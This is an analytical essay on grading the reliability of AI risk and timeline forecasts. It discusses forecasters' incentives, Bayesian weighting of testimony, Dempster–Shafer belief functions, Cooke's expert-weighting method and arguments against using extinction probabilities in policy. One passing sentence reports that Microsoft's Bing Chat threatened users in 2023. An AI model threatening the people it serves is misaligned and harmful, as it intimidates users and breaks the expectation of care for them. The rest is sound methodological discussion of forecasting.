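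Companies can also influence a score without paying for the test. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LM Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, but released a substantially different version. Sarma and colleagues add that third-party tests often produce much lower scores than developers report. A grader should therefore note who ran a test and who paid for it, as well as who made the forecast.

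### Error without a motive

People can also make large mistakes in a convenient direction when they have nothing to gain. METR's early 2025 trial covered 16 programmers and 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided which tasks they could do with AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%. Afterward, they believed AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. METR paid them by the hour, so they had no financial reason to overstate the tools' benefits.

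The slowdown finding is out of date. When METR repeated the experiment with later tools, returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, although neither result ruled out zero gain. Both figures probably understate the gain, partly because some programmers held back tasks they might have to do without AI.

The 2025 trial still shows how badly people can judge their own speed. The Anthropic staff who reported a fourfold uplift probably have a financial stake, and they have the same difficulty judging their speed. Surveying people with no stake would remove only the first problem. Graders should mark down self-reports under source and method even when there is no conflict of interest.

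### Selection and group identity

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons unrelated to money why estimates of AI risk may be too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. Anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably fear that it will go badly. Within the AI safety community, they argue, a high P(doom) has become a way to signal identity and commitment. They also suggest that people who already worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting, because forecasting overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and ranks AI among the most neglected risks. The log score's harsher penalty for underestimates would push these forecasters' numbers up further.

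Narayanan and Kapoor don't measure these effects, and the evidence is mixed. In Grace and colleagues' survey, respondents who had thought more about smarter-than-human machines gave higher estimates. This may be because worried people think about the subject more, or because studying the arguments persuades people. Superforecasters belong to a community that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to lean towards worry, yet their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%.

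Other incentives lower estimates. AI researchers whose warnings persuade governments may face restrictions on their own work, and a company about to sell shares has reason to seem safe. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they set those reasons aside, arguing that the burden of proof falls on high estimates because people use them to support policies that restrict freedom.

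That is a defensible rule for an official deciding whether to impose a restriction. But a grader has to rate how reliable an estimate is, and one that is too low is as unreliable as one that is too high. Officials who leave AI unrestricted because they think the risk is tiny are also relying on an estimate.

Another reply is that people who predict extinction gain little from being right. A company that predicts AGI and builds it gets rich, but nobody can collect on a correct forecast of extinction. A bet can't provide the reward either. A doubter could pay the forecaster $100 now in return for $250 in 2040 if humanity survives, but that amounts to a loan at nearly 7% a year, and the forecaster might get similar terms from a bank.

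People who forecast extinction could not collect a reward after it happened, but they can benefit beforehand from grants, book sales and invitations. They also risk little by being wrong. If humanity survives, someone who said 10% can say that survival was always more likely, or that the warnings worked. Sceptics risk little too, because nobody would be left to blame them if extinction happened. Neither group has much financial reason to be accurate.

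### Whether judging by motive is a fallacy

One objection to rating incentives is that a claim is true or false whoever makes it, and that attacking a speaker's motives instead of the argument is a fallacy. This objection is strongest where readers can check the work. If a forecaster publishes a model, anyone can change the inputs, and any shares the forecaster owns don't affect the arithmetic. But sponsored trials suggest that even work that passes the usual checks can be biased.

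The objection is much weaker for claims that people accept on trust, and a bare P(doom) is one of them. The value of someone's word depends on how much more likely they are to say a thing if it is true than if it is false:

odds after hearing it = odds before × P(says it if true) / P(says it if false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance (an invented figure) that the risk from AI is high, and then hears someone say that it is high.

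| Speaker | Says so if true | Says so if false | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Gains from a high estimate | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Loses from a high estimate | 40% | 5% | 47% |
| Would say so regardless | 100% | 100% | 10% |

A speaker's motive can make a statement worthless as evidence, but it can't make it evidence for the opposite view. Someone who thinks Amodei's warnings are pure marketing should give them no weight, rather than conclude from them that AI is safe.

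Sincerity doesn't remove the problem. *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (Cowen, 2026) argues that the heads of the leading AI companies sincerely believe the world would be best served if their own company won the race, even though their selfish motives favor the same outcome. Cowen may be right, but people who sincerely believe what suits them will also make convenient claims when those claims are false, and that is enough for the formula to apply.

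Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, proposes two better tests, neither of which requires guessing people's motives. The first is whether people without the stake say the same thing. In the 2024 wave of Grace and colleagues' survey, 1,580 researchers responded, most of them academics with no company affiliation, and more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or comparable disempowerment. The second test is whether the statement came before the stake. Alexander points out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.

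These tests are strong evidence against the theory that companies invented the danger to sell shares. They are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since academics in AI also chose their field, and people convinced of AI's power are more likely to found AI companies. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and so has a stake in early dates, but that is a poor reason to dismiss the tests, because anyone can check them.

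### How to record an incentive

A grader can record an incentive without deciding whether it changed the estimate. The record needs to include whether the speaker disclosed the incentive, which way it would push the estimate, how large it is, and whether the statement runs against the speaker's interest.

Disclosure covers funding, employment and shareholdings. Sarma and colleagues, for example, state that gifts and grants from philanthropic supporters helped fund their work, and they link to a list of donors. Graders need disclosure to fill in the other entries, but it should earn no credit for accuracy. Among the most-cited trials, results favoured the sponsor in 90% of those with a full public protocol and 84% of those without one, so openness about methods was not associated with less favourable results.

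The direction rating is whether the stake would push this particular estimate up or down, and raters can answer "disputed." The size rating can be a rough band, from a consultant's fee to a founder's fortune, and should include reputational stakes.

Statements against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight, but they are hard to identify. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* that Amodei made this admission weeks before Anthropic's expected stock market listing. The admission went against the company's interest, but it was about AI's benefits, so it doesn't make his P(doom) estimate more credible.

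Outsiders lack the facts to judge the incentives of Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic over safety in September 2026. A public warning costs a former employee more if that person still holds shares, for example. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that, in the same week, a researcher still at Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. That looks like a statement against interest, but candour about danger may be part of what Anthropic sells, since its president praised the company's "safety-first" culture on the day it listed.

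These entries are illustrations.

| Estimate | Known stake | Direction | Size | Against interest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 | Sells AI and needs investors | Earlier | Very large | No |
| Amodei's P(doom) of 10–25% | Co-founder and chief executive | Disputed | Very large | Disputed |
| Daniel Kokotajlo's move in late 2025 from about 2027 to about 2030 | Lead author of *AI 2027* | Earlier | Mostly reputation | Yes |
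| LeCun's P(doom) below 0.01% | A rival research programme | Lower | Large | No |
| Grace and colleagues' 5% median | Respondents' careers in AI | Unclear | Small for each person | Unclear |

A grader should use these entries to decide how much independent checking an estimate needs, but should not adjust the estimate itself. Lundh and colleagues' ratios describe how often results favour a sponsor, not how far any one estimate is off. In the statin experiments, discounting the industry's figures would have moved them further from the independent ones.

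## Combining the ratings into one grade, with a worked example

Most readers want one grade rather than separate ratings for an estimate's method, sample, track record and incentives. Different rules for combining the ratings can rank the same estimates differently, so a grader should choose a rule before seeing which estimate it favours.

### Rules that combine ratings

GRADE raters start at a set level and subtract for each fault. Readers can trace every lost level to a reason, but the scale has a floor, so an estimate with many faults, such as the tournament experts' 3%, can improve and still get the lowest grade. Strengths also earn little credit, so a forecaster who publishes every input gets the same grade as one who merely avoids a serious fault.

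Another option is to use the worst rating as the grade, as the reviewers of breast cancer screening models did with each model's inputs. This suits a calculation with several steps, whose result is no more reliable than its weakest step. It suits the four criteria less well, because a good rating on one can partly offset a bad rating on another. For example, a forecaster's financial stake matters less if anyone can redo the calculation. Also, if a missing track record counts as the lowest rating, every extinction estimate gets the bottom grade, since nobody has a relevant track record.

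In a weighted sum, the grader turns each rating into points, multiplies them by a weight for that criterion and adds up the results. Any strength can then make up for any weakness, so a big enough survey could outweigh a question that measures the wrong thing. The points also imply that moving from "weak" to "fair" is worth as much as moving from "fair" to "strong". The weights would be subjective, because nobody can yet check which ratings go with accurate long-range estimates.

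The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, rates its findings using a two-way table. It judges the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. It then states its confidence on a five-step scale from very low to very high. Confidence rises with stronger evidence and greater agreement, but the panel's guidance doesn't fix a level for each of the nine combinations. The panel expresses probability separately, with words such as "likely". Beard and colleagues recommend this framework to researchers who study threats to human survival. The entries below illustrate how the framework might treat AI.

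| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers have rapidly increased the computing power they use for training | Robust | High | Very high |
| Human-level AI will arrive before 2030 | Medium | Low | Low |
| The chance of AI extinction by 2100 is above 1% | Limited | Low | Very low |
| The chance of AI extinction is about 10% (241 language models) | Limited | High | Up to the authors |

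Agreement is low in the second row because the AI Futures forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, while the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects artificial general intelligence by 2050. In the last row, a grader who counted the language models' agreement as support would rate the estimate too highly. The table also leaves out incentives and track record.

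A grader can also publish the ratings as a profile, with no total. Beard and colleagues did this when they rated ten methods of estimating existential risk on their four criteria, from very low to high. A profile shows every rating, but readers will combine the ratings by their own unstated rules. The reviewers did so themselves when they named toy models and opinion surveys as the best of the methods that small research groups can use more easily. A stated rule would have exposed an inconsistency in this choice, because in their own table fault trees, which break a disaster down into the failures that could cause it, match surveys on three criteria and beat them on usefulness.

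Assessors can also give both a total and a profile. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a workbook in which assessors of AI systems record the evidence and assumptions behind each risk estimate. The workbook then combines the results into a report card. A reader who doubts the total can check the entries.

### Belief and plausibility

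All these rules leave the estimate itself alone. Lohn proposes changing its form, using a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory. An opinion about catastrophe becomes a triplet of numbers that add up to one:

[certainty for, certainty against, ignorance]

*Belief* in the catastrophe is the certainty for it. *Plausibility* is one minus the certainty against it, so it includes everything the expert doesn't know. Lohn gives the example of a courtroom witness who is 80% reliable and accuses a suspect. The testimony justifies 80% belief in the suspect's guilt but no belief in innocence, because if the witness is unreliable, the testimony gives the jury no information either way.

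Suppose an expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and admits no ignorance. Written as certainty for, certainty against and ignorance, that is [0.2, 0.8, 0]. An analyst who judges the expert 30% reliable multiplies the first two numbers by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance. The result is [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], with a belief of 0.06 and a plausibility of 0.76. To recover a probability, Lohn divides the certainty for catastrophe by the sum of the certainties for and against it. That gives 0.06/0.30, or 20% again, so the analyst has recorded doubt about the expert without changing the expert's estimate.

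Triplets can also show what a disagreement is about. In Lohn's example, the skeptics at 0.001 might hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], and the concerned group at 0.25 might hold [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. These triplets match the groups' probabilities and contain the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. The groups would then differ only in how much evidence they saw against catastrophe. Nobody knows whether they thought this way, because nobody asked them to rate the evidence on each side.

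A serious drawback of plausibility is that, for small risks, it mostly reflects the analyst's opinion of the source. If an expert states probability *p* and the analyst assigns reliability *r*, the plausibility is 1 − *r*(1 − *p*), which is close to 1 − *r* whenever *p* is small. With 30% reliability, the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% has a plausibility of 70.1%, and the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers has 71.5%, although the second estimate is thirteen times the first. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and prompt stronger policy. An official who acted on "70% plausible" would be responding mainly to the source's low reliability rating.

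The reliability figure is also hard to choose. Lohn's 30% is only an illustration, and the army captains in Samet's study disagreed widely about what number "fairly reliable" meant.

### Combining two experts

If a second expert says 15% and is also 30% reliable, that expert's triplet is [0.045, 0.255, 0.7]. The analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other.

| | 20% expert: for (0.06) | 20% expert: against (0.24) | 20% expert: ignorance (0.7) |
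|---|---|---|---|
| **15% expert: for (0.045)** | 0.0027, for | 0.0108, conflict | 0.0315, for |
| **15% expert: against (0.255)** | 0.0153, conflict | 0.0612, against | 0.1785, against |
| **15% expert: ignorance (0.7)** | 0.0420, for | 0.1680, against | 0.4900, ignorance |

The product of one expert's certainty and the other's ignorance counts toward the certain expert's side. The products add up to 0.076 for catastrophe, 0.408 against, 0.49 for ignorance and 0.026 for conflict, where one expert's certainty contradicts the other's. Of two common rules, Yager's adds the conflict to ignorance, giving [0.076, 0.408, 0.516], and Dempster's discards it and scales up the rest, giving [0.078, 0.419, 0.503]. The results are close because there is so little conflict. Under both rules, belief in catastrophe is higher than either expert's alone, because each expert adds some evidence for it.

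The choice of rule matters a lot when experts conflict. The best-known example comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, whose objection Lohn cites. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and allows 1% for a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also allows 1% for a tumour. Dempster's rule discards the diagnoses they disagree on and gives a tumour a probability of 100%, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

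Some experts on AI risk disagree about as sharply. Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9% gives [0.999, 0.001, 0], and Yann LeCun's "below 0.01%", taken as 0.01%, gives [0.0001, 0.9999, 0]. The conflict between them is 0.9989. Dempster's rule discards this conflict and returns a 9.1% chance of catastrophe with no ignorance, which neither man would accept. Yager's rule returns a belief of 0.01% and a plausibility of 99.9%, a range that reflects the disagreement but is too wide to be useful.

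The trouble largely disappears if the analyst first treats both as 30% reliable. Dempster's rule then gives a belief of 0.23 and a plausibility of 0.77, and Yager's gives 0.21 and 0.79. In the cases where the rules are most needed, the result therefore depends mostly on the analyst's reliability figure.

Both rules also assume that the experts are independent. If they aren't, the results can be as strange when the experts agree as when they conflict. Suppose twenty experts each say 20% and each is 30% reliable. Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 1.1% and a plausibility of 1.4%, because it treats each expert's estimate as separate evidence favoring no catastrophe by four to one. That would be right if the twenty had studied different things. If they had read the same papers, the answer should stay near 20%.

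Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who rely on the same evidence. The analyst takes the geometric mean of the experts' corresponding numbers, then rescales the results to add up to one. For the 15% and 20% experts this gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], so ignorance stays at 0.7 instead of falling to about 0.5. To choose between the methods, analysts would need to estimate how correlated the experts' errors are.

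Lohn admits that the different rules can produce strange results, and that nobody can yet show that belief and plausibility are more accurate than probabilities. The argument for using them is that they communicate doubt better. A grader could collect triplets from experts for that reason, but shouldn't publish a combined plausibility as though it were a risk.

### Weighting experts by their scores

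Roger Cooke's classical model uses ordinary probabilities but gives some experts' opinions more weight than others. Cooke and two colleagues proposed it in 1988, and analysts have since used it for questions about nuclear safety, volcanoes and melting ice sheets. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain the procedure in *Expert Elicitation*.

Each expert answers the questions of real interest and a set of test questions, often about ten, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each question the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Over ten questions, about one true value should fall outside its range. A well-calibrated expert has a 0.07 chance of three or more such misses, a 0.01 chance of four or more, and a 0.002 chance of five or more. An expert's *statistical accuracy* score is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at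 least as badly.

Since an expert could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, the analysts also compute an *information* score, which rises as the ranges narrow. They multiply it by the accuracy score to get the expert's weight, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight. Accuracy affects the weight far more than information does, because it varies between experts by many orders of magnitude, while information typically varies by a factor of about three.

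In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine specialists answered 13 test questions about quantities such as fish catches, whose true values US agencies published later. Their accuracy scores varied widely, from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. Weighting all nine equally gave a combined score of 0.044, while weighting them by performance, which used only two of them, gave 0.93. The two methods produced similar median cost estimates, but the equal-weight ranges were 34% wider.

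*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) tested the method on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. About three-quarters of the experts gave ranges that would fail an ordinary statistical test of accuracy. The researchers set weights using 80% of each study's test questions and scored the combination on the rest, so that the weights weren't judged on the same answers that produced them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

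They also checked whether the best experts had just been lucky. They shuffled the answers among each panel's members 1,000 times and counted how often a shuffled panel did as well as the real one. If the differences between experts were luck, about two or three of the 49 real panels should have had a higher average accuracy than 95% of their shuffled versions, but twenty did. Some experts are better than others at stating their uncertainty, and the difference lasts from one question to the next.

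Cooke's method cuts the error in point predictions by 39% compared with averaging the experts' best guesses. Cooke and colleagues describe this as a "65% reduction", but their figure comes from an error ratio of 1.65. Asking experts for ranges and combining these with equal weights already cuts the error by 32%. Weighting the experts by their performance on test questions cuts it by only a further 12% or so. On new questions, the weighted combination was slightly less statistically accurate than the equal-weight one, and its main benefit was narrower ranges. Cooke helped evaluate the method he invented, but the data are public and anyone can repeat the analysis.

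Easier substitutes for test questions have performed poorly. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched years of experience and publication records but not performance. Weights based on citations also produced combined estimates with unacceptably low accuracy in some cases. These results are a reason not to weight P(doom) estimates by the fame of the people who give them.

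### Finding test questions for AI

Good test questions come from the experts' own field and resemble the questions of interest. General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, are unsuitable because experts answer them no better than other people, and their scores don't predict performance in their field. The analysts need facts that the experts can reason about but haven't seen, such as figures from a forthcoming report.

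Such facts exist for AI timelines. A panel could give ranges for METR's next time horizon, for the results of an unpublished trial of coding tools, or for an AI company's measured speed-up before the company publishes it. The AI Futures forecasters could take the same test, and their scores would be direct evidence of how reliable their estimates are for inputs such as coding uplift.

Extinction is much harder. Colson and Cooke say that expert judgement works best on quantities that people could measure in theory but can't in practice, such as how poisonous a new substance is to humans. They consider it unsuitable for fields that lack relevant expertise and related measurements, and say that predictive expertise may not exist where outcomes depend heavily on behaviour. Extinction caused by AI would depend on the behaviour of governments, companies and machines not yet built. Beard and colleagues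 add that there is no obvious way to tell how success at short-term prediction relates to success at long-term prediction.

Most studies of AI risk have not used test questions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) asked experts how much AI would help ransomware criminals and measured how closely each expert's answers followed the group's. The researchers warn that every expert could be far from the truth. Comparing each expert with the group can still reveal careless answers. One expert gave the same estimate for every test task linked to a risk factor, although an AI that succeeds at harder tasks should help criminals more.

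*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, calls calibration against known outcomes a key unresolved challenge. Participants discussed using language models as simulated experts, because real ones are scarce and expensive. But researchers can check simulated experts only against human experts, who disagree with each other, or against test questions, so the calibration problem remains.

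Cooke and colleagues also object to the common practice of sending a questionnaire to many experts and relying on enough of them to reply. They say analysts should distinguish such surveys sharply from structured expert judgement. By that standard, the survey by Grace and colleagues is a good record of opinion but a poor measure of uncertainty about extinction.

### Four estimates on four criteria

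The grades below are illustrations, and another grader could reasonably change several of them. "Strong", "fair", "weak" and "none" compare an estimate with other AI estimates, not with medical evidence. "Unknown" means no relevant record exists.

| Estimate | Source and method | Sample | Track record | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters: 0.38% chance of AI extinction by 2100 | Fair: clear deadline and months of argument, but no calculation to check | Fair: proven forecasters, who shared their arguments | Unknown: none on extinction | Strong: little to gain from either answer |
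| AI author survey: 5% median for extinction or similar disempowerment | Weak: quick answers, and new wording moves the median to 10% | Fair: wide recruitment, correlated errors | Unknown: none on extinction | Fair: careers in AI, direction unclear |
| AI Futures Project: superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 | Strong: published model and outside criticism, despite redacted evidence | Weak: a few colleagues | Fair: a year of scored predictions, which ran too fast | Weak: reputations tied to early dates |
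| Sam Altman: "legitimate AI researcher" at OpenAI by March 2028 | None: no published method, and OpenAI defines the milestone | None: one person | Weak: OpenAI says it met its 2026 target | None: a very large stake in early dates |

In the table, the survey's "fair" combines a high rating for recruitment with a low one for independence. The AI Futures method is rated "strong" for its published reasoning, not for the precision of its date. A reader's comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the forecasters' January 2026 ranges for the arrival of superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles were 2027 and 2195, and Eli Lifland's were 2028 and 2165.

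The tournament's rating also depends on using the figure as a record of what forecasters thought in 2022. The figure would deserve a lower rating as a guide to the risk seen from late 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows how much such forecasts depend on the speed of AI progress. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

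Three rules can turn the ratings into one grade:

- **Subtract:** start at "high", take off one level for each "weak" and two for each "none".
- **Worst rating:** use the lowest of the four.
- **Average:** count "strong" as 3, "fair" as 2, "weak" as 1 and "none" as 0, with equal weights.

Each rule needs a way to handle "unknown". The grader can count it as "none" or leave the criterion out.

| Rule | Treatment of "unknown" | Tournament | Survey | AI Futures | Altman |
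|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract | Counts as none | Low | Very low | Low | Very low |
| Worst rating | Counts as none | None | None | Weak | None |
| Average | Counts as none | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Subtract | Left out | High | Moderate | Low | Very low |
| Worst rating | Left out | Fair | Weak | Weak | None |
| Average | Left out | 2.33 | 1.67 | 1.75 | 0.25 |

### Which differences depend on the rule

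Whether the tournament or the AI Futures timeline ranks higher depends on the rule for combining ratings, the treatment of an unknown track record, and the weights. If "unknown" counts as "none", the two tie under subtraction and averaging, and AI Futures comes first under the worst-rating rule. If the grader leaves the unknown rating out, the tournament comes first under all three rules. When "unknown" counts as "none", doubling the weight on track record puts AI Futures ahead, by 1.8 to 1.4, while doubling the weight on incentives puts the tournament ahead, by 2.0 to 1.6.

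The order of the survey and the AI Futures timeline also depends on how "unknown" is treated. AI Futures scores higher in all three rows where "unknown" counts as "none". When "unknown" is left out, the survey scores higher under subtraction, ties under the worst-rating rule and scores slightly lower on the average.

The treatment of missing records therefore matters at least as much as the choice of rule, and both treatments are faulty. Counting "unknown" as "none" repeats the mistake of Samet's captains, who treated an unknown source much like a bad one. Leaving "unknown" out of the grade gives the tournament a "high" for a forecast on which nobody has a record, and would give forecasters a reason to avoid being scored. Grading the other three criteria and printing "no relevant record" beside the result avoids both faults, but the estimates would no longer share a single scale.

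Under every rule in the table, the tournament ranks at or above the survey, and the AI Futures timeline ranks at or above Altman's forecast. The worst-rating rule sometimes produces a tie. In each pair, the first estimate is rated at least as high as the second on every criterion where both have a rating, so no rule can reverse the order unless it lowers a grade when a rating improves. Small disagreements between graders would not put Altman's forecast ahead of the AI Futures timeline either, because the timeline leads by at least one step on every criterion. The tournament's lead over the survey is less secure. If a grader rated the tournament's sample "weak" because its forecasters talked for months, the survey would be ahead on that criterion, though the tournament would still have the higher average.

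Readers are also most likely to need these two comparisons. Someone deciding how seriously to take the risk of extinction has to choose between 0.38% and 5%, and someone planning for automated research has to choose between 2027 and March 2028. The rules disagree on whether a probability of extinction is more reliable than a date for an automated AI researcher, but few people need to make that comparison.

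The two numbers from the tournament itself get nearly the same ratings. The experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% came from the same procedure, neither has a relevant track record behind it, and both panels were small. The clearest difference is in incentives, because some of the experts have careers in AI. Grading the 0.38% as more reliable would depend mostly on one judgement about motive, so a grader would do better to give both numbers the same grade.

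## What a grade leaves out, and how to act on a low one

The four criteria rate how an estimate was made. A grader can apply all four correctly and still miss facts that would change how much a reader should trust the estimate.

### Good arguments from unknown people

Most of the criteria concern the person making an argument, so a sound argument can get a low grade. For example, a grader would have marked down the pseudonymous writer titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model on sample and track record, because it came from one person whose forecasting record most readers didn't know. Yet anyone with a spreadsheet could confirm its main point about the model's growth curve.

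The source-and-method rating rewards people for publishing their reasoning, but a published argument can still start from a false premise. A grader has to read the argument to find out, and errors can be hard to spot. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere distrusts long chains of reasoning built on imprecise concepts, and gives the example of a tax on land values. In theory the tax distorts nobody's decisions, because nobody can make more land, but someone has to measure the land's value, and that step may introduce inefficiency.

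Arguments for AI catastrophe also have several steps. If an argument depends on five claims, and each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 59%. Defenders reply that there are many routes to disaster, so multiplying along one route gives too low a figure. Sempere thinks the risk is more like a chain of steps than a set of alternative routes, but would give some probability to each view.

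Sempere also argues that people find and spread arguments selectively. Someone who thinks the case for AI doom is absurd usually moves on to other work, while someone who finds it convincing may spend years improving it. Most objections are therefore first attempts, and experienced defenders have answers ready. Sempere quotes a colleague who compares this to Christian apologetics, which has many more full-time defenders than critics. A newcomer who weighs the published arguments fairly may still find one side stronger because more people have worked on it.

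This selection doesn't make the conclusion false. Sempere's colleague concedes that it also affects young scientific theories that later prove right, and Sempere still puts the chance of doom at around 10%. The imbalance has probably shrunk, since Narayanan and Kapoor now argue the sceptical side at length. A grader could record whether anyone has put comparable effort into the opposing case.

### Mistakes that every method shares

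Researchers can estimate how far respondents share errors by checking settled questions. But a mistake that matters only once AI surpasses people won't show up in questions about benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues describe one possible mistake of this kind. Surveys, platforms and models all forecast the arrival of AGI as though AI had a single level of ability that will one day cross a threshold. AI's abilities are uneven, and a system that beats people in 80% of fields may be close to AGI or far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. Defining AGI as matching experts at *every* task keeps the threshold meaningful, but progress towards it remains hard to measure. If the methods all rely on the same wrong measure of that progress, their dates could agree and all be wrong.

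Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability assumes the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

"Probing the Improbable" calls an estimate suspect when the chance of a flaw in the argument behind it is much larger than the probability it gives. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the reasoning behind the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% estimate is flawed, and that the risk is 10% if it is (both figures are invented). The combined risk is 0.95 × 0.38% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.86%, and more than half of it comes from the possible flaw. The same correction would only reduce an estimate of 80% to 76.5%.

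Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, so anyone who corrects for that chance is guessing. That is true, but leaving the correction out amounts to guessing that it is zero.

### Evidence that nobody has collected

A grade covers only the evidence that exists. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives several reasons why the evidence on AI is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court.

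Some harms are also easier to measure than others, and an unprecedented disaster produces no evidence before it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes led engineers to neglect warnings.

Forecasters can also neglect the most useful questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find events that would change people's estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds.

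Among questions that settle by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Questions about harms from AI made up 20% of the new set but only 7% of the platforms' set. The panel had only eight people, but the result suggests that a platform can collect thousands of forecasts that provide little information about extinction.

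### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. Moore's Law became self-fulfilling in this way. A warning of disaster can also lead people to prevent the disaster, and the forecast then counts as a miss in the forecaster's track record.

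Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if governments do nothing and 2% if they act, and that the chance they act is ten times the published estimate. If a forecaster publishes 10%, governments are certain to act and the real chance falls to 2%. If the forecaster publishes 2%, governments have a 20% chance of acting and the real chance is 8.4%. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is about 5.6%.

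Publishing both conditional figures, 10% and 2%, avoids the problem and also shows governments how much acting would help. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for that reason. But "do nothing" is hard to define for AI. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares AI with asteroids, whose danger without human action is well defined. AI poses no danger without human action, and companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. A forecaster therefore has to specify which safety work counts as normal business and which counts as acting.

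### The case against using extinction probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who restrict AI because of a probability estimate therefore need a justification that could persuade a sceptic. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three kinds: past cases, a theory, and the forecaster's proven skill. They conclude that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI have none of these.

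Past cases are useful when they resemble the event. For car accidents, choosing a different set of past drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to match with past cases. A Greek exit from the euro, which people feared in 2015, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI is far more unusual than even these political events.

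Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, support part of this argument. They show that statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a reference class for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single prediction. The tools could therefore help an insurer, but they would not solve the problem for a forecast of human extinction, which is a single event.

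A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. For asteroids, physicists can use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin the world's farming. AI forecasters have no comparable theory. Guesses about how much computation the brain performs are much weaker, and they can't be used to tell whether people would lose control of an AI system.

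The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's skill, which nobody has demonstrated in predicting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They found speculation instead of quantitative models in the written explanations from the 2022 tournament. One idea was that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster at lower temperatures.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how officials will use the numbers. If billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic steps such as stopping AI development. People also interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, presented a P(doom) of 15% as optimistic, while Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that word for a figure about a thousand times smaller. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the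 risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on them, but the milestone has to be relevant to policy. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that number, but the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought too weak a test to matter for policy.

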